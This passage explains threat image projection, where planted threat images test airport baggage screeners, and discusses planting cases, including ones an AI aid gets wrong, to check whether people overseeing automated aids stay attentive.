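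Airports have used planted test cases for years. In a technique called threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe it as a way to measure screeners' performance. It can reveal changes that ordinary records would miss. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study that used these images and found that screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

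Judging an individual screener takes many planted images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results and using a large, representative library of threats. A screener who catches 40 of 50 planted threats has a measured detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The images also have to look real, or screeners will learn to recognise the fakes.

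For AI aids, the most useful planted cases are ones the AI gets wrong, because they show whether the person is still checking. An employer can't measure the change in attention from logs alone, but can do so by planting similar cases before and after introducing the aid. Someone must make sure that a planted bug never reaches customers and that nobody calls in a patient because of a planted tumour.

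Planting cases may not be enough to keep people alert. In the 1992 experiment, participants with the 56.25% system had to catch the seven faults it missed every ten minutes, and they did no better than participants who had to catch two. Airport screeners have a stronger reason to pay attention, because their employers can use the results from planted cases to identify poor performers.
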